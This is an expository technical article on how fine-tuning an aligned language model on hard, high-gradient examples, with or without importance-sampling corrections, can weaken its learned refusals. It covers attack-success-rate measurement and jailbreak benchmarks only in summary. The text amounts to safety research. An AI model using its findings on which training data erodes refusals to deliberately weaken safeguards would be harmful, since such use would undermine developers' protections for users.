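# When emphasizing hard training examples erodes a model's prior safety behaviors

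## Background: fine-tuning, hard examples and learned refusals

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further, usually on a few thousand examples of some task. Most chat models that companies fine-tune are aligned, meaning their developers have already trained them to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for working malware. Those refusals depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters, so it can weaken the refusals as a side effect.

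Suppose a software company wants a chat model to answer its customers' questions. It has 15,000 harmless question-answer pairs but can afford to train on only 3,000. An engineer proposes keeping the 3,000 answers that the model currently predicts worst, since it has little to learn from answers it would have given anyway. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018) offer some support for this in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, which recommends spending computation on the examples that change the model most. But Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, recommend leaving such examples out, because training on them does the most damage to refusals. The company therefore has to consider whether the engineer's selection would make the model answer requests it used to refuse.

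### Loss, gradient and gradient step

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training compares these probabilities with the next token in the training text. If the model gave that token probability $p_y$, the loss is $-\log p_y$, which is zero when $p_y = 1$ and about 4.6 when $p_y = 0.01$. The loss of a whole example is normally the average over the tokens of its answer. Since only the wording in the training text counts as correct, the loss penalizes the model even for preferring a true answer in different words.

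The gradient of an example's loss, $g_i$, has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A gradient step moves the parameters $\theta$ a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_i$$

The step size $\eta$ is a small number that the engineer sets. The gradient norm $\|g_i\|$ is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. At a fixed step size, an example with a gradient norm of 10 moves the parameters ten times as far as one with a norm of 1. (Real training averages gradients over a batch of examples, and the usual optimizers rescale the entries before applying them. The single plain step is still the place to start.)

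Loss and gradient norm are easy to confuse, and for a single token one can work out exactly how they differ. In terms of the scores $z$, the loss is

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Differentiating the loss with respect to one score $z_k$ gives two terms. The first is $-1$ if $k$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. The second is $e^{z_k}$ divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, which is the predicted probability $p_k$. The gradient with respect to the scores is therefore the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) gives this derivation term by term, and Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, call the result the prediction error.

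If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.2, the gradient's entry for that token is $-0.8$ and the other entries add up to $+0.8$. No entry can be larger than 1 in size, and the gradient cannot be longer than $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, but the loss can grow without limit. The figures below assume that all the remaining probability is on a single wrong token, which makes the gradient as long as it can be for a given probability of the correct token.

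| Probability of the correct token | Loss | Length of the gradient at the scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.27 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.40 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 1.41 |

Between the last two rows the loss doubles, while the gradient at the scores grows by about one percent.

By the chain rule, the gradient for each parameter is the gradient at the scores multiplied by the sensitivity of the scores to that parameter, which varies from example to example. Katharopoulos and Fleuret bound an example's gradient norm by a constant times the length of the gradient at the last layer's outputs, which can be computed without backpropagating through the rest of the network. They prefer this bound to the loss, which they consider a poor approximation of the gradient norm. One possible reason, based on the table, is that a ranking by loss still separates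 badly predicted tokens whose gradients at the scores are almost equal.

Answer length makes the two measures diverge further. *LESS* (2024), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, found that examples with shorter answers have larger gradient norms. Its tentative explanation treats each token's gradient as a part common to the whole answer plus noise. Averaging over many tokens cancels the noise and leaves a shorter vector. This explanation is rough because neighboring tokens are not independent. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) tracked 1,000 held-out examples while a Llama 2 model trained, and the correlation between gradient norm and number of answer tokens stayed negative throughout. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) found that the norm fell roughly as one over the logarithm of the answer's length. These results depend on averaging over tokens, and summing instead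 would restore much of the weight of long answers.

### Four meanings of "hard"

In both recommendations, a hard example is one with a high loss or a large gradient under the current model. "Hard" has other meanings in related research, and some of the apparent support for training on hard examples comes from that research.

Difficulty can be measured by how often a model succeeds over repeated attempts. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) defines a question's expected success rate as the probability that an answer sampled at random from the model is correct. It treats separately whether at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Success rates matter most in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own scored attempts. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) recommends training on hard problems in this setting, but it estimates their difficulty before training starts, and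 the model never has to imitate a supplied answer. Its result may well be right and still not answer the software company's question.

Problems that are hard for people are not always hard for models. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) compared the error rates of a population of models with human difficulty labels on two sets of competition mathematics problems and found rank correlations of 0.354 and 0.535. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found less agreement, with little or no positive correlation between difficulty for models and human-based measures on most of its datasets. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026) also distinguishes difficulty signals that depend on the task from those that do not, such as how unlikely the text of a question alone is under a pretrained model.

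A training example can have a high loss even when the question is easy for both people and the model. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the target answer is "Paris". A chat model can answer this correctly on every attempt, but it would normally begin with "The capital of France is", so it gives "Paris" a low probability as the first token. The loss is therefore high, and the gradient norm is probably large too, because there are no further tokens to average over. Conversely, a long worked solution to an olympiad problem can have a low average loss even though people find the problem hard and the model fails it on most attempts, because most tokens in the solution are predictable from the ones before.

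The Paris case is typical. Bach and colleagues sorted 10,000 examples from Dolly, a public set of harmless instructions and answers, by their gradient norm under the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the high-norm group, the average answer had 11.5 tokens, the average loss was 5.23 and the average norm was 16.77. In the low-norm group, the averages were 201.7 tokens, a loss of 1.67 and a norm of 1.35. A loss of 5.23 on a token means that the model gave it a probability of about half a percent. Classification and short factual questions made up much of the high-norm group. Bach and colleagues describe these examples as format mismatches, where the target answer is terse and the model would have given a wordy one. If that holds for the software company's data, the engineer's rule would select many short answers, and not necessarily the questions that are difficult for customers or the model.

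### Refusals and how researchers measure them

Before alignment, a model has learned from vast amounts of text but does not reliably refuse unsafe requests. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard alignment pipeline, which starts with supervised fine-tuning on instructions and continues with reinforcement learning from human feedback to reinforce the behavior developers want and discourage unsafe answers. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety dataset that pairs unsafe prompts with refusals. A model can learn these refusals as it learns any other answer, by training with the same next-token loss. The refusal loss is the average loss on a set of correct refusals, and it measures how improbable they are under the current model.

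The usual test of an aligned model is to send it harmful requests and count how many it answers. The share it answers is the attack success rate (ASR), and a lower rate is safer. Because each test involves hundreds of requests, another model nearly always judges which responses count as answers. Bach and colleagues send 520 requests from AdvBench and use the classifier Llama Guard 3 to label each response safe or unsafe. *ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to grade each response from 1 to 5 for compliance with the harmful goal, and counts a 4 or 5 as a successful attack.

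These choices can change the measured ASR substantially. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any fine-tuning, Bach and colleagues report an ASR of 2.1%, while Qi and colleagues (2026) report 39.5%. The choice of requests probably explains most of the gap, since the higher figure, from *ASCENT*, is based on 200 jailbreak prompts worded to get around refusals. The judge seems to matter less. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge changed the rates for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B by at most two percentage points. ASR is therefore useful for measuring changes within one experiment, but usually not for comparing levels between papers. Small differences deserve caution even within one experiment, because *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that safety evaluations of fine-tuned models are inconsistent.

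The discovery that harmless data can raise this rate dates from 2023. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over ordinary instruction data, then sent each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories. GPT-4 graded the answers, and only the worst grade, a 5, counted. After training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the harmful share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. After Dolly it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. (The starting values differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction placed before the conversation.)

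Deliberately harmful data does far more damage than harmless data. In the same work, 100 harmful examples took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 91.8%. But the loss of safety from harmless data was more troublesome for ordinary customers, because they had no reason to expect it and no filter for harmful content would have caught it. Qi and colleagues (2023) suggested two possible causes, forgetting of the earlier training and a tension between being helpful and being harmless, but did not decide between them. They also found that larger step sizes and smaller batches generally made the harm worse, and guessed that large, unstable updates were responsible. Alssum and colleagues later saw ASR rise after fine-tuning on math word problems, movie-review sentiment and code, which they attribute to forgetting. None of these results alone identifies which training examples do the damage.

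### The effect of one step on refusals

A first-order approximation makes it possible to ask that question of a single example. Let $L_{\text{safe}}$ be the refusal loss and $g_{\text{safe}}$ its gradient, the safety gradient. Take one gradient step of size $\eta$ on training example $i$, which has nothing to do with safety. For a small step, the refusal loss changes by

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\,\langle g_{\text{safe}},\, g_i\rangle = -\eta\,\|g_{\text{safe}}\|\,\|g_i\|\cos\varphi$$

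The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. The angle between the gradients is $\varphi$. *GRACE* (2026), a method for selecting reasoning data, uses a Taylor expansion to derive the same expression for any target loss, with an error that shrinks as $\eta^2$. It also separates out the cosine.

The step on example $i$ makes refusals more probable if the inner product is positive and less probable if it is negative, even if the example's content is harmless. For example, if the norms are 2 and 10, the cosine is $-0.05$ and the step size is 0.01, the refusal loss rises by 0.01. With a cosine of $+0.05$, it would fall by the same amount. The gradient norm scales the effect but does not change its sign. At equal angles and step sizes, a typical example from the high-norm group of Bach and colleagues would change the refusal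 loss about twelve times as much as one from their low-norm group.

Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how well the approximation holds at different step sizes on two models. They shifted the parameters by known amounts, predicted the change in safety from the gradient, and measured the actual change on 100 held-out harmful prompts. At a quarter of the update size that their method uses, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96 and agreed in sign 97.4% of the time. At twice that update size, the figures were 0.77 and 85.7%. This is good evidence that the approximation works for small steps, but they built the shifts from the main components of the safety gradient itself, where the first-order term is largest. The gradient of an ordinary training example may be almost at right angles to the safety gradient, which would make the neglected terms relatively more important. A fine-tuning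 run also consists of many steps, and both gradients change along the way.

A second gap lies between refusal loss and ASR. ASR counts finished answers, so it has no usable gradient, and Hu and colleagues point out that any gradient method needs a smooth substitute. They use the score of the token "I" (as in "I cannot") minus the score of "Sure" at the start of the response. This difference and ASR need not change together. In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, a small shift in the scores changes the probability of an aligned answer in proportion to $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability before the shift. This factor is about 0.01 for a prompt that the model refuses 99% of the time and 0.25 for one that it refuses half the time. Other things being equal, the same shift therefore changes the probability about 25 times as much for the second prompt. As a result, the margin between the refusal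 and compliance scores can shrink on many prompts before ASR rises much.

### What each recommendation optimizes

Katharopoulos and Fleuret aim to reach a low average training loss as quickly as possible. They draw examples roughly in proportion to gradient norm, which makes each step a less noisy estimate of the step the full dataset would give. They also scale down the updates from examples they draw often, so that the average update stays the same. They tested this on image classifiers and other networks, none of which had learned refusals. The engineer's plan discards the easier 12,000 examples without any such scaling, so it changes what the model learns as well as how fast it learns.

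Bach and colleagues aim to teach a model a new task while preserving its refusals of harmful requests. They drop the examples with the largest gradients and train on those near the median, after finding that the high-gradient examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) more than a random sample did. Their method needs no safety data, so a company that has none can still use it.

The two goals can diverge because the customer-service dataset contains no refusals. The loss on that dataset can fall quickly while the refusal loss, which the training objective does not include, rises. The theory behind efficient sampling uses the norm $\|g_i\|$ and the average gradient of the task, but not $g_{\text{safe}}$. The safety recommendation also ranks examples by $\|g_i\|$, which does not distinguish a step that weakens refusals from one that strengthens them. The filter works as a general rule only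 if large gradients on harmless data tend to point against the safety gradient, or if large steps do harm that the first-order formula does not capture.

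## Why sampling large-gradient examples reduces noise in training

The average gradient of all 15,000 examples determines the exact direction in which the software company's training loss falls fastest. Computing that average before every step would be far too slow, so each step uses an estimate from a few examples drawn at random. Noise in the estimate wastes part of each step. Efficiency researchers recommend large-gradient examples because drawing them more often, with a suitable correction, makes the estimate less noisy.

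### Drawing an example more often and scaling it down

Let there be $N$ examples with average gradient $\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i$. Ordinary training draws every example with the same probability. Corrected sampling, known in statistics as importance sampling, draws example $i$ with probability $p_i$ and multiplies its gradient by $1/(Np_i)$. An example that comes up twice as often as under uniform sampling therefore counts half as much each time. The update uses the scaled gradient

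$$\hat g = \frac{g_i}{N p_i}$$

and its average over many draws is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \sum_i p_i\,\frac{g_i}{N p_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i = \bar g$$

The probabilities cancel, so any set of positive probabilities gives the same average update. They do not cancel in the average squared length, where the scaling factor appears squared:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2 = \sum_i p_i\,\frac{\|g_i\|^2}{N^2 p_i^2} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \frac{\|g_i\|^2}{p_i}$$

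Katharopoulos and Fleuret show why a smaller value is better. If $\theta^*$ denotes the best parameters, the expected squared distance to them after one step is

$$\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2 - 2\eta\,\langle \theta-\theta^*, \bar g\rangle + \eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2$$

Only the last term depends on the probabilities. To minimize it, Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Learning*, use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares:

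$$\Big(\sum_i \|g_i\|\Big)^2 = \Big(\sum_i \frac{\|g_i\|}{\sqrt{p_i}}\,\sqrt{p_i}\Big)^2 \le \Big(\sum_i \frac{\|g_i\|^2}{p_i}\Big)\Big(\sum_i p_i\Big)$$

The last sum equals one, so the mean squared size of the update is at least the square of the average gradient norm. It reaches that minimum when $p_i$ is proportional to $\|g_i\|$.

Suppose four examples have gradient norms 1, 1, 1 and 9. Under uniform sampling, the mean squared update length is $(1+1+1+81)/4 = 21$. The probabilities that minimize it are 1/12 for each easy example and 9/12 for the hard one. Correcting for these unequal probabilities multiplies the easy gradients by 3 and the hard one by 1/3, so every update has length $12/4 = 3$ and the mean squared length falls to 9. In general, optimal corrected sampling gives every single-example update the same length, the average gradient norm, so a hard example never moves the parameters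 further in one step than an easy one.

The saving of 12 is the variance of the four norms, so it would be zero if they were equal. In chat data they can be very unequal. Bach and colleagues measured average norms of 16.77 and 1.35 in high-norm and low-norm groups of Dolly examples. If a dataset had equal parts of both groups, and every example had its group's average norm, the sampler would draw high-norm examples 93% of the time and scale their gradients by 0.54. It would scale the gradients of the rarely drawn low-norm examples by 6.7. The mean squared size would fall from about 142 to 82.

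The high-norm answers are also much shorter, so each takes less compute to process. For convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima), Mohri and colleagues prove that sampling by gradient norm takes no more total compute than uniform sampling whenever an example's gradient norm and the compute it requires are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Fine-tuning a language model is not a convex problem, so the proof does not cover it, but these answers do show the negative correlation.

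### Estimating the gradient norms cheaply

Computing the ideal sampling probabilities requires the gradient norm of every example under the current model, which takes more computation than the sampling saves. In *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training*, Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2017) used the loss instead and trained a small second network to predict it. On handwritten digits, their loss-based sampling reduced the number of passes over the data about sixfold. Sampling by the true gradient norm took more than 100 times as long in wall-clock time.

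Their 2018 paper replaced the loss with the last-layer bound. Using a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, they compared each method's sampling probabilities with the ideal ones for 16,384 points. The summed squared error was 0.017 for the loss and 0.002 for the bound. Sampling by loss increased the variance of the gradient estimate, especially early in training. In *Online Importance Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Optimization* (2023), Salaün, Huang and colleagues use the gradient at the scores directly. Their method keeps a running importance estimate for each example and updates it each time the example is sampled, so it needs no separate pass to compute the estimates.

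Poor estimates of gradient size can make corrected sampling worse than uniform sampling. *Safe Adaptive Importance Sampling* (Stich, Raj and Jaggi, 2017) gives an example with two gradients of equal size, for which uniform sampling is optimal. Sampling in proportion to valid but loose upper bounds of 2 and 3 raises the mean squared size of the gradient estimate by about 4%, and using lower bounds of 1 and 2 raises it by 12.5%. The most dangerous error is underestimating a large gradient, because the sampler then rarely draws it and multiplies it by a large factor when it does. Similarly, *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) shows that the more a corrected sampler avoids mislabeled examples, the larger their weights become. A common safeguard is to mix in some uniform sampling, which caps the weights.

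Even good scores have to pay for themselves. Katharopoulos and Fleuret draw a large batch of $B$ examples uniformly, score all of them with a forward pass, and then draw a smaller batch of $b$ for training. They assume that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass. If a forward pass on one example costs 1 unit, a step costs $B + 3b$. Uniform sampling could reach the same noise level with a batch $\tau$ times larger, at a cost of $3\tau b$. Corrected sampling is therefore worthwhile when

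$$B + 3b < 3\tau b$$

Their estimate of $\tau$ simplifies to the mean of the squared norms divided by the square of the mean norm. For the norms 1, 1, 1 and 9, it is 21/9, or 2.33. With $B = 3b$, as in their fine-tuning experiment, $\tau$ must exceed 2. The four-example dataset meets this condition. The Dolly mixture, at about 1.7, does not, although variation within the two groups would raise its value. Their algorithm re-estimates $\tau$ throughout training and samples uniformly until $\tau$ exceeds a threshold. Early in training from scratch, the norms are nearly equal, so favoring large-gradient examples has no benefit.

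### Measured gains

In 2018, Katharopoulos and Fleuret compared sampling large-gradient examples with uniform sampling, giving each method equal training time. Sampling large-gradient examples reduced test error from 34% to 32% on CIFAR-100 and from 8.7% to 7.9% on CIFAR-10, an easier image set with ten classes. On CIFAR-10, it also made the training loss more than ten times lower. Test error improved most in fine-tuning, when they adapted a pretrained image network to classify indoor scenes. After half an hour, the error was 28.06%, against 33.74% with uniform sampling. They argue that a pretrained network soon handles many of the new examples correctly, so the remaining gradients are concentrated in a few. An aligned chat model is also pretrained, so this result is more relevant to the software company than the results for networks trained from scratch.

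Ariafar, Mariet and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting Is Worth the Wait*, found that substituting the method for ordinary training did not alone improve a standard search for good hyperparameters (settings such as the step size). The benefit depended heavily on $B$, and they had to tune $B$ along with the other hyperparameters.

Two papers from 2026 apply corrected sampling to language models. *Sample-Adaptive Zeroth-Order Post-Training* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on MeZO, a fine-tuning method that saves memory by avoiding backpropagation. MeZO shifts all parameters slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and measures the difference in loss. The size of this difference is, on average, proportional to the gradient norm, so the paper's method uses it to score each example without extra computation. Because a single score is very noisy, the method keeps a moving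 average of each example's scores. It also reserves 10% of the sampling probability for uniform draws.

On a sentiment task, the corrected method reached MeZO's final training loss with 4,000 forward passes instead of 24,000 for RoBERTa-large, and with 6,000 for Phi-2 and Llama 3. A rival method that uses curvature information also needed 6,000 on Llama 3, but each update took about 2.5 times as long. Llama3-8B's average accuracy over eight tasks rose from 75.7% to 79.6%, with two tasks accounting for more than half of the gain. Wan and colleagues argue that better sampling helps methods without backpropagation more because their gradient estimates are much noisier, so ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to speed up fourfold.

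Mohri and colleagues work with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model generates several answers to each question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The size of the advantage closely tracked the gradient norm. They sample answers in proportion to the size of the advantage divided by the square root of the answer's length, then correct the sampled answers' weights. With this method, Qwen3-8B matched ordinary GRPO's best accuracy on competition mathematics using 51% fewer tokens in the update phase. This overstates the practical gain somewhat, since ordinary GRPO improved very slowly near its peak. By a more lenient comparison, the reduction was 17%. Both figures exclude the computation needed to generate the answers. Peak accuracy hardly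 changed (58.5% against 58.3%).

In this setting, the sampler favors rare successes on difficult questions and rare failures on easy ones. For example, if one of eight attempts at a question is right, its advantage is about 2.6, while each wrong attempt has an advantage of about −0.4. These favored answers differ from the high-loss answers of supervised fine-tuning, and the model wrote all of them itself. In a related theoretical result, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) finds that sampling questions in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards and rescaling the gradients gives GRPO's normalized update for the sampled question, up to a constant factor.

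### The expected effect on refusals

The first-order formula for the refusal loss is linear in the update, so its average depends only on the average update. Under corrected sampling the expected change is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L_{\text{safe}}] \approx -\eta\,\langle g_{\text{safe}},\, \mathbb{E}[\hat g]\rangle = -\eta\,\langle g_{\text{safe}},\, \bar g\rangle$$

which is also the value for uniform sampling. For plain gradient steps of the same size from the same parameters, corrected sampling therefore does not change the expected safety drift to first order, however often it draws the hard examples.

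Suppose that the hard example in the set of four has a cosine of $-0.05$ with the safety gradient, whose norm is 2, and that the step size is 0.01. An unscaled step on the hard example raises the refusal loss by 0.009. Under uniform sampling, that step occurs a quarter of the time, for an average increase of 0.00225. Under corrected sampling, the step occurs three quarters of the time but is one third as large, which gives the same average. Without the scaling, the average would be 0.00675. The safety findings about high-gradient data are therefore relevant to the engineer's plan, which has no correction, but do not by themselves count against the 2018 method.

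Corrected sampling does not remove drift. If the full dataset's average gradient points against the safety gradient, the corrected updates will too, on average.

### Noise along a safety-relevant direction

The company will train and deploy only one model, and noise makes that model's refusals better or worse than the average over many possible runs. Noise also affects the refusal loss through curvature, which the first-order formula leaves out. Corrected sampling minimizes the total noise across all directions, but it can increase the noise in some of them.

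For a direction of length one, $u$, the mean squared component of the update is

$$\mathbb{E}\langle u, \hat g\rangle^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \frac{\langle u, g_i\rangle^2}{p_i}$$

When $p_i$ is proportional to the gradient norm, each example's contribution to this sum is its contribution under uniform sampling times the ratio of the average gradient norm to its own. Corrected sampling therefore increases the contributions of examples with smaller-than-average gradients in every direction where those contributions are nonzero, and reduces the contributions of examples with larger gradients.

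In the example with norms 1, 1, 1 and 9, suppose the three small gradients share a direction that matters for refusals, and the large one is orthogonal to it. The average norm is 3, so the small examples' contributions triple and the large example's falls to a third. This calculation follows directly from the formula but does not come from any of the cited papers.

| Quantity | Uniform sampling | Corrected sampling |
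| --- | --- | --- |
| Average update along the safety-relevant direction | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average update along the hard example's direction | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Mean squared update, total | 21 | 9 |
| Mean squared update along the safety-relevant direction | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Mean squared update along the hard example's direction | 20.25 | 6.75 |

Subtracting the squared average gives the variance, which rises ninefold along the safety-relevant direction, from 0.19 to 1.69, even though the total variance falls from 15.4 to 3.4. In *Multiple Importance Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Estimation*, Salaün, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe the general problem that a single sampling distribution has to compromise among all the parameters, because minimizing the error for each one would require a separate distribution. They combine a few distributions, each suited to a subset of the parameters.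 Their method doesn't single out a safety-relevant direction, though one could in principle add a distribution for it.

Whether the example resembles real fine-tuning depends on which gradients overlap with the safety gradient. The results of Bach and colleagues suggest that the large ones do. If so, the last row applies, and corrected sampling makes the refusals less noisy.

### Where the correction stops being exact

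The cancellation requires the optimizer to apply the scaled gradient unchanged. Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. *Adam with Bandit Sampling for Deep Learning* (2020) uses the scaled gradient in both averages. The average gradient stays the same as under uniform sampling, but the average square changes because the method is designed to reduce it.

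We can calculate the size of this effect if the two directions in the table are two separate parameters and the running averages have settled. With one example per step, Adam moves the hard example's parameter by an average of $2.25/\sqrt{20.25} = 0.5$ step sizes under uniform sampling and $2.25/\sqrt{6.75} = 0.87$ under corrected sampling. The average movement of the safety-relevant parameter falls from 0.87 to 0.5. So under Adam, corrected sampling shifts the average update toward the hard example. Larger batches shrink the shift because they average out most of the noise. With 16 examples per batch, the average movement of the hard example's parameter rises only from 0.92 to 0.99. Kutsuna (2025), in *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training*, reports that corrected sampling works with Adam if one adjusts the step size. That result concerns training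 efficiency, and a single adjustment for all parameters would not restore the original balance between them.

Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length to that length, has a similar effect. If the limit is 2 and each step uses one example, clipping under uniform sampling cuts the hard gradient from 9 to 2, and the hard example's average pull drops from 2.25 to 0.5. Corrected sampling produces updates of length 3, which clipping cuts to 2. The hard example's average pull is then 1.5, three times its clipped pull under uniform sampling, and the easy examples' pull falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Clipping limits the influence of extreme examples in ordinary training, and corrected sampling undoes much of that by splitting one long update into several short ones. If those examples weaken refusals, the company would lose some protection that it may not have known clipping provided.

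Scaling can also trigger clipping. *Not all tokens are needed (NAT)* (2026) trains on a random fraction of tokens and scales their gradients up to compensate. The gradient estimate stays correct on average, but its mean squared size grows as the fraction shrinks, so more updates are clipped. Katharopoulos and Fleuret used both Adam and clipping for a recurrent network that classified handwritten digits, so the correction was not exact in that experiment.

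In practice, the result is also limited because it holds for each step, not for a whole run. Less noise lets training lower the task loss faster, and if lowering it also weakens refusals, they weaken sooner. Engineers may also raise the step size. Kutsuna defines an effective batch size, the size of the uniform batch that would be equally noisy, and uses it to adjust the step size automatically. In the four-example case, a corrected batch of 16 is as noisy as a uniform batch of about 73. The expected drift per step grows in proportion to the step size, and Qi and colleagues (2023) found that larger step sizes generally made the loss of safety worse. If the company stops at a fixed task loss, it should expect roughly the same drift as with uniform sampling, but if it keeps its old number of steps, the model may drift further and lose more of its safety behavior.

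None of the experiments above measured refusals. They measured training loss, accuracy and cost, and several of the models had never been aligned, including the Qwen3 base models that Mohri and colleagues trained. Others may have tested refusals, but for now the argument that corrected sampling is roughly neutral for safety relies on the algebra. To test it, one could fine-tune the same aligned model twice on the same harmless data, once with uniform sampling and once with corrected sampling, then compare the attack success rates both at equal task loss and after equal numbers of steps.

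## What changes when hard examples count for more in the loss

The software company's engineer plans to keep the 3,000 hardest examples and train on them without scaling down their loss. Many published methods similarly draw hard examples more often or multiply their loss by a larger weight, and omit the scaling that would restore the original average update.

For the four gradients of length 1, 1, 1 and 9, under uniform sampling the hard example contributes 9/4 = 2.25 to the average update and each easy one contributes 0.25. If the sampler draws the hard example nine times out of twelve without scaling its gradient down, its contribution triples to 9 × 9/12 = 6.75, while each easy example's contribution falls by two thirds, to about 0.08. If the three easy gradients all point the same way, the hard example's contribution rises from three times their combined contribution to 27 times. Lowering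 the step size shortens the whole update but doesn't change that ratio.

### Methods that omit the correction

Loshchilov and Hutter (2015), in *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks*, rank all training examples by their latest known loss. The probability of drawing an example falls exponentially with its rank, and a setting $s$ fixes the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities. With $s = 100$, the top tenth of the ranking gets about 37% of the draws, and with $s = 10^8$ it gets about 84%. The method made training on handwritten digits about five times faster, or three times faster once they tuned the hyperparameters of every method. Adding a version of the correction lowered validation accuracy in all cases. On CIFAR-10, their preliminary experiments showed no benefit over ordinary shuffling.

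The practice is older in object detection. Most successful detectors already used some form of hard negative mining, which collects background regions that the detector mistakes for objects. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) moved the selection into the training loop and extended it to all classes.

Selective-Backprop, from Jiang, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers*, is simple enough to give in full:

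1. Run a forward pass on the next batch and compute the loss of each example.
2. Add each loss to a record of the most recent $R$ losses, and find its percentile $q$ in that record, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
3. Select the example with probability $q^\beta$.
4. Put the selected examples in a buffer. When the buffer holds a full batch, compute the gradient of their ordinary, equally weighted loss, update the model and empty the buffer.

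On average, the method selects a share $1/(\beta+1)$ of the examples, which is a third when $\beta = 2$. At that setting, an example at the 90th percentile has an 81% chance of selection, compared with 25% at the median and 1% at the 10th percentile.

Selective-Backprop speeds up training by skipping backward passes. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of time and a backward pass takes 2, ordinary training takes 3 units per example. With $\beta = 2$, Selective-Backprop takes 1 unit to score each example and 3 more for each of the third it selects, since the implementation repeats the forward pass. The average is 2 units per example, so training runs 1.5 times as fast if it needs the same number of passes over the data. Jiang and colleagues measured speedups of 1.2 to 1.5 on CIFAR-10, about 1.2 on CIFAR-100, and up to 3.5 on SVHN, a set of 600,000 photographed house numbers. They expect the method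 to work best on datasets with many redundant or easy examples. Stricter selection sped up learning further but could raise the final error, and ordinary training reached lower error when given a very long time.

Distributionally robust optimization uses explicit weights instead of sampling. It asks which weights $w_i$, adding up to one, would make the loss worst, and charges a penalty for uneven weights:

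$$\max_w \; \sum_i w_i L_i - \tau \sum_i w_i \log (N w_i)$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}$$

and putting these weights back gives the loss that the model then minimizes, $\tau \log \frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{L_i/\tau}$. For large $\tau$ this is close to the average loss, and for small $\tau$ it is close to the largest single loss. The choice of $\tau$ matters a great deal. At the average losses of the two Dolly groups, 5.23 and 1.67, $\tau = 1$ gives a high-norm example 35 times the weight of a low-norm one, and $\tau = 5$ gives it twice the weight. Either factor comes on top of the twelvefold difference in gradient norm.

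### A different loss to minimize

With fixed weights, training minimizes a weighted average of the losses instead of the plain average. The weights matter when the training answers conflict, but they need not change the final model if one set of parameters fits every answer perfectly, because those parameters minimize both averages.

Suppose the training data contain the question "What is the capital of France?" four times, three times with an answer that begins "The capital of France is" and once with the single word "Paris". The model has to divide the probability of the first token between "The" and "Paris". The table shows the split that minimizes each loss for this question. The fixed weights are 9/12 for the "Paris" example and 1/12 for each of the others.

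| What the model minimizes | Final probability of "Paris" |
| --- | --- |
| Average loss | 25% |
| Robust loss with $\tau = 1$ | 37% |
| Average squared loss | 39% |
| Largest single loss | 50% |
| Average loss with fixed weights | 75% |

Fixed weights have the largest effect because, unlike weights that follow the current loss, they do not shrink as the model learns the terse answer.

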